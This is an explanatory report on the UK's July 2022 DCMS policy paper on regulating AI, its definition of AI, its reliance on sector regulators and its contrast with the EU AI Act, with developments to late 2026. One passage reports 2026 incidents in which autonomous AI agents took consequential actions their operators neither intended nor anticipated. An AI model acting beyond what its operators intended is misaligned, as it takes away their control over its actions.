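# The UK's July 2022 Proposals for an AI Rulebook

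## What was published in July 2022, and why

On 18 July 2022 the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. DCMS proposed no new AI law for the time being. Instead, existing regulators in fields such as data protection, medicines and finance would apply six general principles to the AI used in their fields. The government's press release that day, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, gave the proposals their popular name. The name is misleading because the paper contained no binding rules. As of December 2026, after several changes of prime minister and one change of governing party, the UK still has no general AI statute and still relies on its existing regulators.

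### A paper without legal force

DCMS published its proposals as a policy paper, which sets out a department's thinking and has no legal force. The paper was meant to prepare for a white paper, due in late 2022. A white paper is a firmer statement of what the government intends to do, and often comes before legislation. A bill is a draft law, which becomes a binding Act only once both Houses of Parliament have passed it and the monarch has assented. The government did introduce a bill on the same day, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, but that was a separate measure on data law.

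Nadine Dorries, then Secretary of State at DCMS, presented the paper to Parliament "by Command of Her Majesty", under the number CP 728. Ministers use this formula to put government documents formally before Parliament. It involves no vote and creates no legal duty. In the foreword, Dorries wrote of "our emerging thinking". DCMS had yet to decide which regulators needed new powers, whether a new body should oversee the whole arrangement, and how to measure success, and it left these questions to the white paper.

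The press release was less cautious than the paper. In one line of the release, the UK government described the principles as ones "that regulators must apply", whereas in the paper DCMS wrote only of regulators being "asked to interpret, prioritise and implement" them. The paper is the better guide, because no statute required regulators to apply the principles. In its September 2022 briefing, *What is the UK's new AI Rulebook?*, the law firm Clifford Chance advised organisations to keep complying with existing law and to consider what the proposals might mean for them later.

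### Growth and Brexit

The paper came out of a programme for economic growth, which explains the "pro-innovation" in its title. The government's 2021 National AI Strategy had set out a ten-year plan for the UK to remain "a global AI superpower". According to DCMS, UK AI companies had attracted $4.65 billion of private investment in 2021, the most in Europe and the third most in the world, and 49 AI companies had received funding for the first time. Dorries hoped that no other country would be more attractive to people starting or expanding an AI company, and saw "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking" regulation as a way to achieve this. The government issued its first AI Action Plan on the same day as the paper, which reported progress on the strategy and set priorities for the following year.

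Brexit was the other motive. A government taskforce on innovation, growth and regulatory reform had looked for ways to use the country's new freedom to write its own rules, and had recommended regulation that was proportionate, experimental and focused on outcomes. DCMS cited its work and presented the AI proposals as part of building "a more nimble regulatory framework now that we have left the EU". The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, a single regulation for every member state, in April 2021, and the UK government advertised "a less centralised approach than the EU" in the subtitle of its July 2022 press release.

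DCMS based its case partly on a wish to differ from the EU, which is a weak reason for choosing any particular design. It also described what it saw as wrong with existing UK law.

### The law and the regulators in 2022

DCMS acknowledged that the UK had no law explicitly about AI, only "a patchwork of legal and regulatory requirements built for other purposes", some of which also covered uses of AI.

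Data protection law had the widest reach. The UK General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Protection Act 2018 apply when an organisation processes personal data, including to develop or train an AI system. They also contain specific requirements on automated decision-making, where a significant decision about a person is made without meaningful human involvement. Equality law applied where the use of AI led to discrimination, as it might if an employer's screening software rejected women more often than equally qualified men. Software that helps to diagnose illness could count as a medical device, in which case it had to meet the product rules for such devices. Financial firms remained subject to financial regulation when they used a model for a task. Among upcoming legislation, the Online Safety Bill had provisions on the design and use of algorithms, and Clifford Chance expected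 the planned Digital Markets, Competition and Consumer Bill to cover some AI as well.

Each of these laws applies to an activity or a harm, so whether it covered an AI system depended on how people used the system. Two organisations could use the same model under quite different rules. In September 2026, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) still described a framework of data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety law, with no single AI statute for the whole economy.

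Responsibility for enforcing the patchwork was just as scattered. These are the main bodies, with what DCMS and Clifford Chance reported of their work on AI by the summer of 2022:

- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. It had published guidance on AI and data protection, advice on explaining AI decisions, and a toolkit for assessing risk.
- Ofcom regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and was preparing to enforce the coming law on online safety.
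- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) protects competition and consumers. It had consulted on how algorithms can harm both.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. With the Bank of England it had run a forum on AI in finance, which reported in February 2022.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.
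- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices. It had begun a programme of changes for software and AI that count as medical devices.
- The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law. It had made AI a priority in its plan for 2022 to 2025 and promised guidance on automated decisions.
- The Health and Safety Executive polices safety at work, and had committed itself to research on AI in the workplace.

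The ICO, Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA also worked together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which is not itself a regulator. In April 2022 the forum published its first two pieces of research on algorithms, one on their harms and benefits and the other on how to audit them.

### Four faults

DCMS argued that having so many bodies active at once had begun to cause four problems: a lack of clarity, overlaps, inconsistency, and gaps.

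DCMS said the law was unclear because lawmakers had not had AI in mind, so whether a law applied to it was often a matter of interpretation. Interpretation costs money, and DCMS gave the example of smaller businesses that may have no legal support. It also imagined a start-up that sells an automated customer service product built on a large language model, which produces text from a short prompt. The company would like to move into legal and financial advice, and perhaps medical advice too. Its managers do not know what compliance would involve in those fields, assume it would be expensive, and hold back from investing.

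Overlaps arise when several regulators oversee an organisation's use of the same AI for the same purpose. DCMS feared that this might create unnecessary, confusing or even contradictory layers of regulation, though it named no case in which this had happened. An overlap could occur when a bank uses AI to score loan applicants. The bank processes personal data, has a duty not to discriminate, and sells a regulated financial product, so the ICO, the EHRC and the FCA could all take an interest in the same refused loan.

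As an example of inconsistency, DCMS noted that the ICO can fine an organisation that breaches data protection law, whereas the EHRC cannot fine one that breaches equality law, although it can pursue damages in judicial review proceedings. The penalty for a badly designed system may therefore depend more on which law its owner has broken than on the harm it does. Clifford Chance pointed out that regulators' rule-making powers also differ. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority have wide powers to write rules that bind the firms they supervise, while the ICO and the CMA have more limited powers. DCMS accepted that some such differences have a clear rationale, and did not propose to give every regulator equal powers.

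The gaps were risks that existing law might not address adequately. DCMS mentioned the need for more transparency and better explanations of AI decisions, incentives for developers to prioritise safety and robustness, and clearer responsibilities among the parties involved. It also reported a concern about AI's effects on society, for example through deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, audio or video that could distort public debate and democracy.

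These four faults need different remedies. Good guidance and closer cooperation may be enough where the law is unclear or two regulators' remits overlap. But guidance cannot give the EHRC the power to issue fines or supply a protection that is missing from the law. DCMS listed all four faults together and concluded that they threatened consumer trust, business confidence and, ultimately, growth. Its first remedy, non-statutory principles, suits the problems of clarity and overlap much better than the gaps.

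The evidence for the damage to growth was also thin. DCMS cited a survey by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, in which 70% of businesses wanted more information about legal requirements on collecting, using and sharing data, which bears on AI only indirectly. In a second survey, 31% of respondents were concerned that the benefits of data and AI would not be felt equally across society, which has little to do with whether the law is clear. The most direct example was Meta, which announced in November 2021 that it would shut down facial recognition on Facebook and cited unclear rules from regulators. But Meta is an American company with users around the world, so its decision is weak evidence about the UK in particular.

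DCMS had also credited the quality of British regulation with helping to attract the investment of 2021. This is compatible with the claim that legal uncertainty was holding the industry back, since regulation can have a good reputation in general and still cause confusion over a new technology. But the industry led Europe in private investment, which makes that claim harder to argue. The faults were real, and the difference in fining powers is documented, but how much harm they were doing in 2022 was still a guess.

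### The call for evidence

To test its diagnosis, DCMS opened a call for evidence on the day of publication. It closed ten weeks later, on 26 September 2022. Anyone, including businesses, academics and civil society groups, could write to the Office for AI, the DCMS unit that handled the responses.

DCMS asked respondents six sets of questions. It asked which gaps, overlaps or contradictions in the existing approach mattered most, and whether respondents agreed with leaving the work to established regulators. It asked whether the proposed principles covered the common risks or left something out, and how best to put the scheme into practice. It also asked about companies that operate in several countries and might face different rules in each. Finally, it asked for robust data sources for monitoring whether the approach was working, either at a single regulator or across the whole system.

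The government also planned to consult regulators directly, and Dorries had already written to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum asking for its views. The press release quoted Wendy Hall, acting chair of the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers. She welcomed the proposals as "important early steps". The white paper that was to build on the responses came out in March 2023, some months late and from a different department.

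### The date, and the departments since

The paper and its press release both date from 18 July 2022. The paper is easy to mistake for a recent one, even for a publication of November 2026, partly because news reports from that week circulate without their dates. For instance, an undated copy of Infosecurity Magazine's *DCMS Sets Out Proposal For New AI Rulebook* describes the paper as "published today".

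A reorganisation of government departments adds to the confusion. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from parts of DCMS and the business department. The UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023) records that DSIT took over both the data bill and the plans for regulating AI. DCMS became the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, "shorn of its digital responsibilities", as the New Statesman put it at the time. A headline about DCMS and AI rules would therefore have looked out of date for more than three years.

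That changed in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. DCMS regained "Digital" in its name and responsibility for telecoms and online safety, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). It has since co-issued an AI announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but it does not lead on AI. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy and for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, judged AI policy the most fragmented part of the new arrangement and doubted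 that the minister nominally in charge would oversee much of it day to day.

### Timeline

- July 2022: DCMS publishes the 2022 paper and opens the call for evidence.
- March 2023: DSIT publishes the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.
- February 2024: Ministers reply to the consultation on the white paper in the UK government's response, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.
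- November 2026: In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.
- December 2026: Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds argues that domestic law cannot put the brakes on the most advanced AI, as reported by Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

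## How the paper defines AI

To apply common principles to AI, regulators need to know which systems count as AI. DCMS thought this hard to settle because it saw little consensus on a general definition among scientists, governments or international organisations. Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her examples of what people call AI include programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, translate text and match photographs of faces. But governments were closer to agreement than DCMS acknowledged, since the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which the UK belongs, had adopted a definition in May 2019.

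### Three options

DCMS considered a fixed definition, no definition at all, and a middle course.

DCMS attributed the fixed definition to the EU, which based its 2021 proposal on the single market's product safety law. DCMS accepted that a fixed definition can help countries harmonise their rules, but rejected one for the UK. It did not think such a definition captured the full application of AI and what this meant for regulation, and it feared that the lack of detail would hinder innovation. The worry is reasonable, since one definition for both medical devices and advertising may suit neither. But DCMS gave no example of a product that the EU's wording would wrongly include or miss.

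Without a definition, each regulator would decide which systems to cover. This would allow the most flexibility, but businesses and the public might have no consistent view of what was regulated. DCMS also feared that the courts would end up defining AI case by case, with different results in different sectors.

DCMS wanted to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself, so it saw no need for one detailed definition to cover every case. It also noted that AI "may take forms we cannot easily define today". It therefore chose to describe two core characteristics of AI and let regulators write more detailed definitions for their own fields and change them over time.

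The paper's middle course reduces the risk of inconsistency but does not remove it, because two regulators can still refine the same characteristics differently. This mattered less in 2022 than it might have, because no legal duty depended on the definition. Equality law, for example, applies to discriminatory software whether or not it counts as AI.

### Adaptiveness and autonomy

DCMS used "adaptiveness" to mean that AI systems often operate partly on instructions that they have learned and "which have not been expressly programmed with human intent". Developers train a system on data, "once or continually", and it then follows patterns and connections that people cannot easily discern.

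The legal problem here is that decisions can be hard to explain. If nobody can say why a system turned down an application, the applicant will struggle to challenge the refusal, and a court to assess it. DCMS was most concerned about decisions on a person's health, wealth or long-term prospects, and about legal disputes, where people expect reasons they can understand. It also said that a system may reproduce errors in its training data.

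Autonomy means that AI automates complex cognitive tasks in fast-moving surroundings, such as driving on public roads. DCMS pointed out that such a system can make decisions "without express intent or the ongoing control of a human". This makes it hard to assign responsibility, because the company that built the system, the organisation that deployed it and the person who used it may each blame one of the others for an action that nobody specifically intended.

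DCMS worked through two cases, one of which was a model that produces text or images from a short prompt. The model is adaptive because it has learned from large amounts of data, often from the public internet, and autonomous because it needs almost no detailed instruction or supervision from the user. DCMS listed three possible concerns: security and privacy problems from the training data, inappropriate or harmful output, and the repetition of biases and stereotypes. None is directly about responsibility, which suggests that the model's autonomy is fairly limited, since a person still writes the prompt and usually decides what to do with the result.

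The other case was the control system of a self-driving car. It learns from driving data how to interpret the road and what to do, and it directly controls the car's speed and direction. Both legal problems are obvious here. DCMS mentioned the danger of unfamiliar situations, the question of who is liable after an accident, and the loss of public trust when nobody can see how the car reached a decision.

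### Five harder cases

The car and the generator are easy to classify. Other systems are less so.

Suppose a benefits office runs a program that rejects every claimant with savings above a fixed limit. The program is not adaptive, because officials wrote the rule. It may issue refusals without anyone watching, but it is best read as not autonomous either, because it does exactly what it was written to do and comparing two numbers is not a complex cognitive task. A regulator concerned with AI would probably accept this reading, since anyone can read the rule and the office is clearly responsible for it. A bad rule can still harm thousands of people, but the data protection rules on automated decision-making do not depend on whether the software is AI.

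A simple credit score is harder to classify. A lender might use logistic regression, a statistical method that uses the records of past borrowers to work out how much weight to give to income, missed payments and other factors. The score is adaptive in the sense that its weights are learned from data, but an analyst can read those weights and see which factor led to a rejection, so the result is easy to explain. The score is also autonomous if it alone decides the application, but not if a loan officer makes the decision. The EHRC would want to cover the score either way, because a model that is easy to read can still repeat past discrimination.

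An officer who approves every result without reading it does little to make a system less autonomous. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that a reviewer needs the permission, the practical power and the time to act on an independent judgement. Crick is chief scientific adviser at DCMS but was writing in a personal capacity. On this view, autonomy depends partly on the organisation that uses the software, so the same credit-scoring software can be autonomous at one bank and not at another.

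A spam filter has both characteristics. It learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not, and then sorts new messages without asking anyone. Regulators would not have to spend time on it under the 2022 approach, because DCMS asked them to concentrate on real and identifiable risks. The definition does not distinguish a spam filter from a system that sorts patients, so regulators have to do that by looking at how each is used.

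A classifier that has learned to recognise tumours from labelled scans is adaptive in DCMS's sense even if its manufacturer has since frozen it so that it no longer changes, because training a system once is enough. If it only marks suspicious areas for a radiologist who examines every scan, it has little autonomy, so it may have only one of the two characteristics. The MHRA would still want it covered, since a missed tumour can be fatal, and can already regulate it if it counts as a medical device.

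AI agents of 2026 have both characteristics to a high degree. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the Minister for AI, Narayan (2026), described several incidents from that summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In each one, the operators gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. The agent alone decided how to do the task, and it took consequential actions that the operators had neither intended nor anticipated. This is almost exactly what DCMS had meant by autonomy four years earlier, and any regulator would want such agents covered. But the definition puts them in the same class as spam filters, and it doesn't indicate which regulator should be responsible when an agent's work falls in no particular field.

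A House of Lords committee held that autonomy in weapons exists on a spectrum and can be present in some critical functions but not others. It asked ministers to adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. Ministers declined, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*.

### Whether a system needs both

DCMS wrote that "this combination of core characteristics" called for a special response from regulators, which suggests that a system must be both adaptive and autonomous to count as AI. If so, a frozen classifier, which no longer learns after training, may fall outside the definition.

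Lawyers have interpreted the wording differently. In *The "Unicorn Kingdom's" AI White Paper*, the law firm RPC treated the combination of the two characteristics as the reason for regulating. RPC was commenting on the 2023 white paper, which contains a similar passage. Jo Frears of Lionshead Law took AI to mean technology with either characteristic or both, according to Practice Source's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation (UK)*. A post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge treated the two characteristics in the 2022 paper as axes for measuring whether a system presents a risk and needs closer regulation.

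Strictly requiring both characteristics is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. DCMS wrote that AI "often" shows a high degree of autonomy, and the white paper attributes decisions without human control only to "some AI systems". Both phrases imply that a system can be AI without much autonomy. Treating the characteristics as separate scales works better in hard cases. A regulator could ask for explanations where a system's logic is obscure, and for clear responsibility where human control is weak, without having to find both. But DCMS never adopted this reading, so a company with a borderline product could not have been sure in 2022 whether the proposals covered it, even though DCMS had criticised existing law for lack of clarity.

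### The EU and OECD definitions

DCMS was criticising a draft of the EU's AI Act. The definition in the final Act, adopted in June 2024, closely follows one that the OECD revised in November 2023. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD adds that AI systems vary "in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

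Autonomy and adaptiveness therefore appear in the British, EU and OECD texts, but with different meanings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require only a small degree of autonomy. A system qualifies even if a person types in the data, as long as it produces an output that nobody has exactly specified. Adaptiveness is optional and refers to learning during use, so that the same input may later give a different result. The frozen tumour classifier is therefore adaptive in the UK's sense but not in the EU's.

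DCMS's "adaptiveness" is closer to what the AI Act calls "inference", which the European Commission regards as indispensable. Inference includes deriving a model from data during development. It also covers programs that reason from knowledge written down by experts, such as early medical diagnosis software. These programs would not be adaptive in DCMS's sense, because people deliberately programmed their instructions.

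The Commission names spam filters and diagnostic devices trained on labelled medical images as examples of AI. It excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which would rule out the benefits program. Its guidelines also exclude systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", because they do not go beyond basic data processing. The Commission does not say outright whether a lender's credit score based on logistic regression is exempt. An agent that plans and carries out a long task would easily satisfy the definition. Most systems that count as AI still carry no duties under the Act, because it regulates them by category of risk.

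The EU's definition therefore looks less fixed than DCMS had suggested. The Commission warns against applying it mechanically and says that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU thus has some of the dependence on case law that DCMS wanted to avoid, and more is at stake because legal duties follow from whether a system meets the definition.

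The OECD's 2019 definition of AI referred to "human-defined objectives", but the 2023 revision dropped that phrase. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that official definitions have gradually stopped mentioning developers, and that policies built on these definitions will obscure who is accountable. The danger is easy to overstate, because a definition does not decide who is liable. But the criticism does apply to DCMS's account of autonomy, which describes the absence of human control but does not mention that somebody chose to do without it.

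### The definition after 2022

The 2023 white paper kept both characteristics and renamed the first one "adaptivity". The UK Government reported wide support for them among respondents to the 2022 paper, and argued that rigid definitions quickly become outdated. It added that training can give systems abilities that their programmers did not foresee. It promised to monitor how regulators defined AI in their own fields and to help align their definitions where needed. A comment in the Law Gazette called it sensible not to attempt a general definition, and described both characteristics as inevitable results of how machine-learning systems are designed.

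The white paper's examples broadened the meaning of autonomy further. One was a healthcare triage system that suggests likely causes and treatments, "either to a medical professional or straight to a patient". If a system that only advises a doctor counts as autonomous, then so does the tumour classifier, even when a radiologist checks every scan. This broader meaning covers the systems that a medical regulator cares about, but it largely abandons the idea that autonomy means acting without human control.

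In chapter 1 of its September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights started from what AI systems do and how they work. It borrowed the House of Commons Library's description of AI as technologies that perform cognitive functions usually associated with humans, such as reasoning and learning. It added that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", the same words a UN scientific panel had used in July. The committee then divided AI into systems that perform one specific task and generative systems built on a foundation model, which is trained on a large amount of data and can do many different things. It described agents as software that makes decisions to pursue set objectives, alone or with other agents, and treated varying degrees of autonomy as a fundamental aspect of current AI.

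This account describes the technology in 2026 more clearly than DCMS's two characteristics do, but it is less useful for explaining why the law might be hard to apply to a particular system. The committee also called for a dedicated AI Bill. In the white paper, the UK Government had justified its loose definition by saying that it was not creating blanket new rules for specific technologies. If a bill imposed new duties on developers or deployers of AI, Parliament would have to decide whether it covered the frozen classifier and the simple credit score.

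## Regulating the use of AI through existing regulators

DCMS's definition of AI was too broad to show which systems needed rules, so its paper needed a separate argument for how to regulate them. DCMS concluded that each regulator should set its own rules for AI in its own field. It argued that the risk of AI depends mainly on where people use it, and that the regulators already working in those settings know them best. It also argued that a fixed central list of risks would over-regulate some uses and go out of date, and that regulators should focus on real risks rather than hypothetical ones.

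### Risk and context

DCMS compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which are also general-purpose technologies, and held that AI's risks "depend principally on the context" of each application. The UK government gave clearer examples in its 2023 white paper. A chatbot that sorts customers' queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis, where a mistake could do more harm. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery carries little risk, even if the machinery is part of critical infrastructure.

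Looking at context also lets a regulator consider what people lose by not using AI. Regulators told the government that risk assessments should include these losses. For example, a hospital that rejects a diagnostic tool because it sometimes makes mistakes may end up with more of them if its doctors are wrong more often than the tool.

However, some risks come from the model itself. If a developer trains a model badly, the same fault can appear in every product that other companies build on it. DCMS partly accepted this by proposing cross-sectoral principles to deal with "underlying issues and risks" common to AI. But it also thought new risks were unlikely to develop consistently across the whole economy, which now looks doubtful. After sessions with firms on AI agents, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) reported that heavy reliance on a few model providers can introduce failures.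 A defender of the 2022 approach can answer that the setting still determines how much a shared fault matters, since an invented fact is more dangerous in a prescription than in a shopping assistant. That is true of such faults, but not of models whose gravest risks do not depend on any one use.

DCMS also assumed that a use has one main context, but agents often have several. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, which summarises a DRCF paper of March 2026, says that agents acting across platforms trigger obligations under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once. The law firm Ashurst makes the same point about a single deployment, and calls a prompt response across regulators "a true test of supervisory collaboration". Context matters as much for agents as for other systems, but companies can no longer use it to work out which regulator to contact.

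### Uses without a regulator

DCMS called the existing regulators "best placed" to spot new risks in their own fields. This is plausible for a body like the MHRA, which already knows how medical devices fail and what evidence to ask manufacturers for. Relying on existing regulators also suited fields that had made their own arrangements. The Ministry of Defence had already published ethical principles for military AI in June 2022, and DCMS wanted defence to keep its own approach. In the white paper, the government added that a new regulator just for AI would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of the existing ones.

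This approach relies on existing regulators, but many important uses of AI have none. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, found in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated. Nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment, even within regulated industries. An uneven network of bodies oversees education and policing. Central government departments often have no direct regulator when they administer benefits or look for tax fraud, and neither do parts of the private sector such as retail. General laws on data protection and equality still apply in these areas, but no specialist body is clearly responsible for making sure organisations follow the government's AI principles.

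The institute also commissioned the law firm AWO to test the law on three imagined cases. In one, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. In another, a lender analyses biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, as part of a mortgage application. In the last, the Department for Work and Pensions deploys a chatbot to advise people applying for benefits. AWO assumed that the government would carry out its white paper and that its data bill would pass in the form it had in 2023. These were its ratings:

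| Case | Legal duties before use | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Could the person discover and prove it? | Legal right to redress | Practical to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift management | Limited | Unlikely | Low to medium | Medium | No |
| Biometric mortgage assessment | Medium | Medium | Poor | Good | Yes |
| Benefits chatbot | Low | Very unlikely | Poor | Medium | Yes |

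The mortgage applicant is best protected because the FCA concentrates on one sector and has strong powers, and because the Financial Ombudsman resolves complaints for free. The main weakness is that the applicant would struggle to find out what the algorithm had done. The worker depends on the ICO and the EHRC, which according to AWO lack the powers, resources and information to protect people reliably. The worker would have to bring a civil claim to enforce data protection rights. The benefits claimant depends on the ICO alone to prevent harm, and the ICO takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. However, the claimant can appeal to an ombudsman afterwards.

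These are lawyers' judgements about invented cases, so they do not show how often such harms occur. But they support DCMS's claim that specialist regulators do the job best, since the one case with a specialist did much better than the others. They also show why relying on specialists will protect people unevenly, since a borrower and a warehouse worker may face equally opaque software but only the borrower has somewhere convenient to complain.

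Recruitment shows how far general regulators can fill such a gap. In the white paper, the government gave the example of a company whose software shortlists job applicants, and hoped that the ICO, the EHRC and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate would write joint guidance for such companies. The ICO has since audited some providers of AI recruitment tools. Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026) describes the ICO's report on the audits as effectively a rulebook for the sector and a reminder that data protection law already imposes rigorous standards on how companies design these tools.

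But the ICO's remit is personal data, and a hiring tool can treat people badly in ways that have little to do with data protection. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes points out that no specific law governs AI in employment decisions (Computer Weekly, *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*). His private bill would create an AI authority to look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) finds that workplace rules leave the harms of algorithmic management, meaning software that does some of a manager's job, "largely unaddressed". Employment was on the Ada Lovelace Institute's list in 2023, so three years of the sector-based approach had not closed this gap.

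DCMS had foreseen the problem in outline. It promised to consider whether gaps in coverage required "a more targeted solution", and in the white paper the government conceded that some risks arise between regulators' remits. It gave the example of self-driving cars. Road safety law works by licensing human drivers, so when software drives, no regulator can fix the problem alone and the government has to step in. A gap can therefore justify extending an existing regulator's remit rather than creating a central AI regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested wider remits for existing bodies, along with an AI ombudsman and possibly a "backstop regulator" for uses that nobody else covers. This is a good answer to the objection as long as someone in government looks for the gaps and Parliament finds time to fill them.

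### A central list of risks

DCMS argued against "a single framework with a fixed, central list of risks and mitigations". It said such a list could not distinguish between applications that look alike but carry different risks, so some harmless uses would face unnecessary rules. The list would also become outdated and waste existing regulators' expertise. The obvious target was the EU's proposed AI Act, though DCMS did not mention the EU in this passage.

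In its press release, the UK government contrasted its plan with the "central regulatory body" in the EU's AI Act. This was misleading, because the 2021 proposal for the Act left most enforcement to authorities chosen by each member state, with a European board to coordinate them.

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, and companies that break these bans can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Some other systems have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most of the rest, including spam filters, have no comparable duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that general-purpose models fall under separate rules, which depend on what the models can do.

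A system can count as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs a safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. It can also count as high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit. Annex III covers a language model when it is used to rank job applicants, but not when it is used to recommend films.

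The EU also regulates AI largely by its use, but its legislators decided in advance which uses were high-risk and attached binding duties to them. DCMS instead expected each regulator to work out its own "risk-based criteria and thresholds", and to begin with guidance or voluntary measures.

The EU never proposed to treat all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, though the government's white paper used the scratch detector to show why doing so would be wrong. The EU's 2021 list covered AI in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity only where the system was a safety component, and a program that looks for superficial scratches would hardly be one. This weakens the charge that a central list over-regulates, but DCMS's general point was stronger. The 2021 draft treated every system on the list as high-risk, and EU legislators later added an exemption for those that pose no significant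 risk, such as systems that only perform a narrow procedural task.

DCMS's prediction that a list would become outdated was also partly right. The 2021 proposal allowed the Commission to add new uses within the eight areas, so the list was never completely fixed. But as the European Parliament records, the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one before the Act became law in 2024. In 2026 they amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, the package delays some requirements, simplifies the obligations of smaller organisations, and restricts AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. The EU has had to revise the text twice in five years, but was able to do so both times.

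Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates for high-risk systems. After the amendments, the main steps are:

- February 2025: the original bans took effect.
- August 2025: the first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect.
- 2 August 2026: transparency duties took effect, including the duty to disclose that a person is dealing with AI.
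- 2 December 2027: the requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III take effect, 16 months later than first planned.
- August 2028: the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect.

The delay does not make compliance any cheaper. In a later article, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. That sum would matter far more to a company with five employees and three listed products than to a large bank. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, a view close to that of DCMS in 2022. It is too early to know whether they are right, because no company has yet had to comply with the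 high-risk requirements and the two approaches can only be compared as plans on this point.

### Hypothetical and early risks

DCMS asked regulators to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and to avoid controls on uses whose risk was "low or hypothetical". The reasoning was that a rule against a harm that never occurs still costs money and may keep a useful product off the market. In the white paper, the government cited a review by Patrick Vallance, its former chief scientific adviser, which warned that regulating AI too early would stifle innovation.

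But "low" and "hypothetical" risks are different, because a low risk may be well documented and a hypothetical one may be very large. A risk may also seem hypothetical only because it is at an early stage, which is hard to tell until someone has been harmed.

The white paper describes six "hypothetical scenarios" of harm from AI. In one, unskilled hackers use language models to write phishing emails and deliver malware. In a footnote, the government cited a security company's report that criminals were starting to use ChatGPT, so this risk was already materialising when the paper went to press.

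Chatbots that offer emotional support have followed a similar path. In the summer of 2022, few regulators would have called dependence on a chatbot an identifiable risk. By December 2025, Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, cited repeated reports of users who had suffered serious mental health problems and delusional spirals. These reports show that a regulator that waits for firm evidence may be dealing with a product that a great many people already use. They do not establish how common the harm is or whether the chatbots caused it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that bad practices would be harder to correct once companies had built risky models into everyday services.

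Waiting for evidence also requires somebody to collect it. If AWO was right that the ICO and the EHRC lack information about what employers and public bodies are doing, a risk in those settings can stay "hypothetical" because nobody has looked for evidence of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New rules* (2024) draws on case studies of how Britain came to regulate finance, medicines and carbon emissions. It recommends setting up and empowering regulators before the evidence is complete. Their functions could then change as more comes in.

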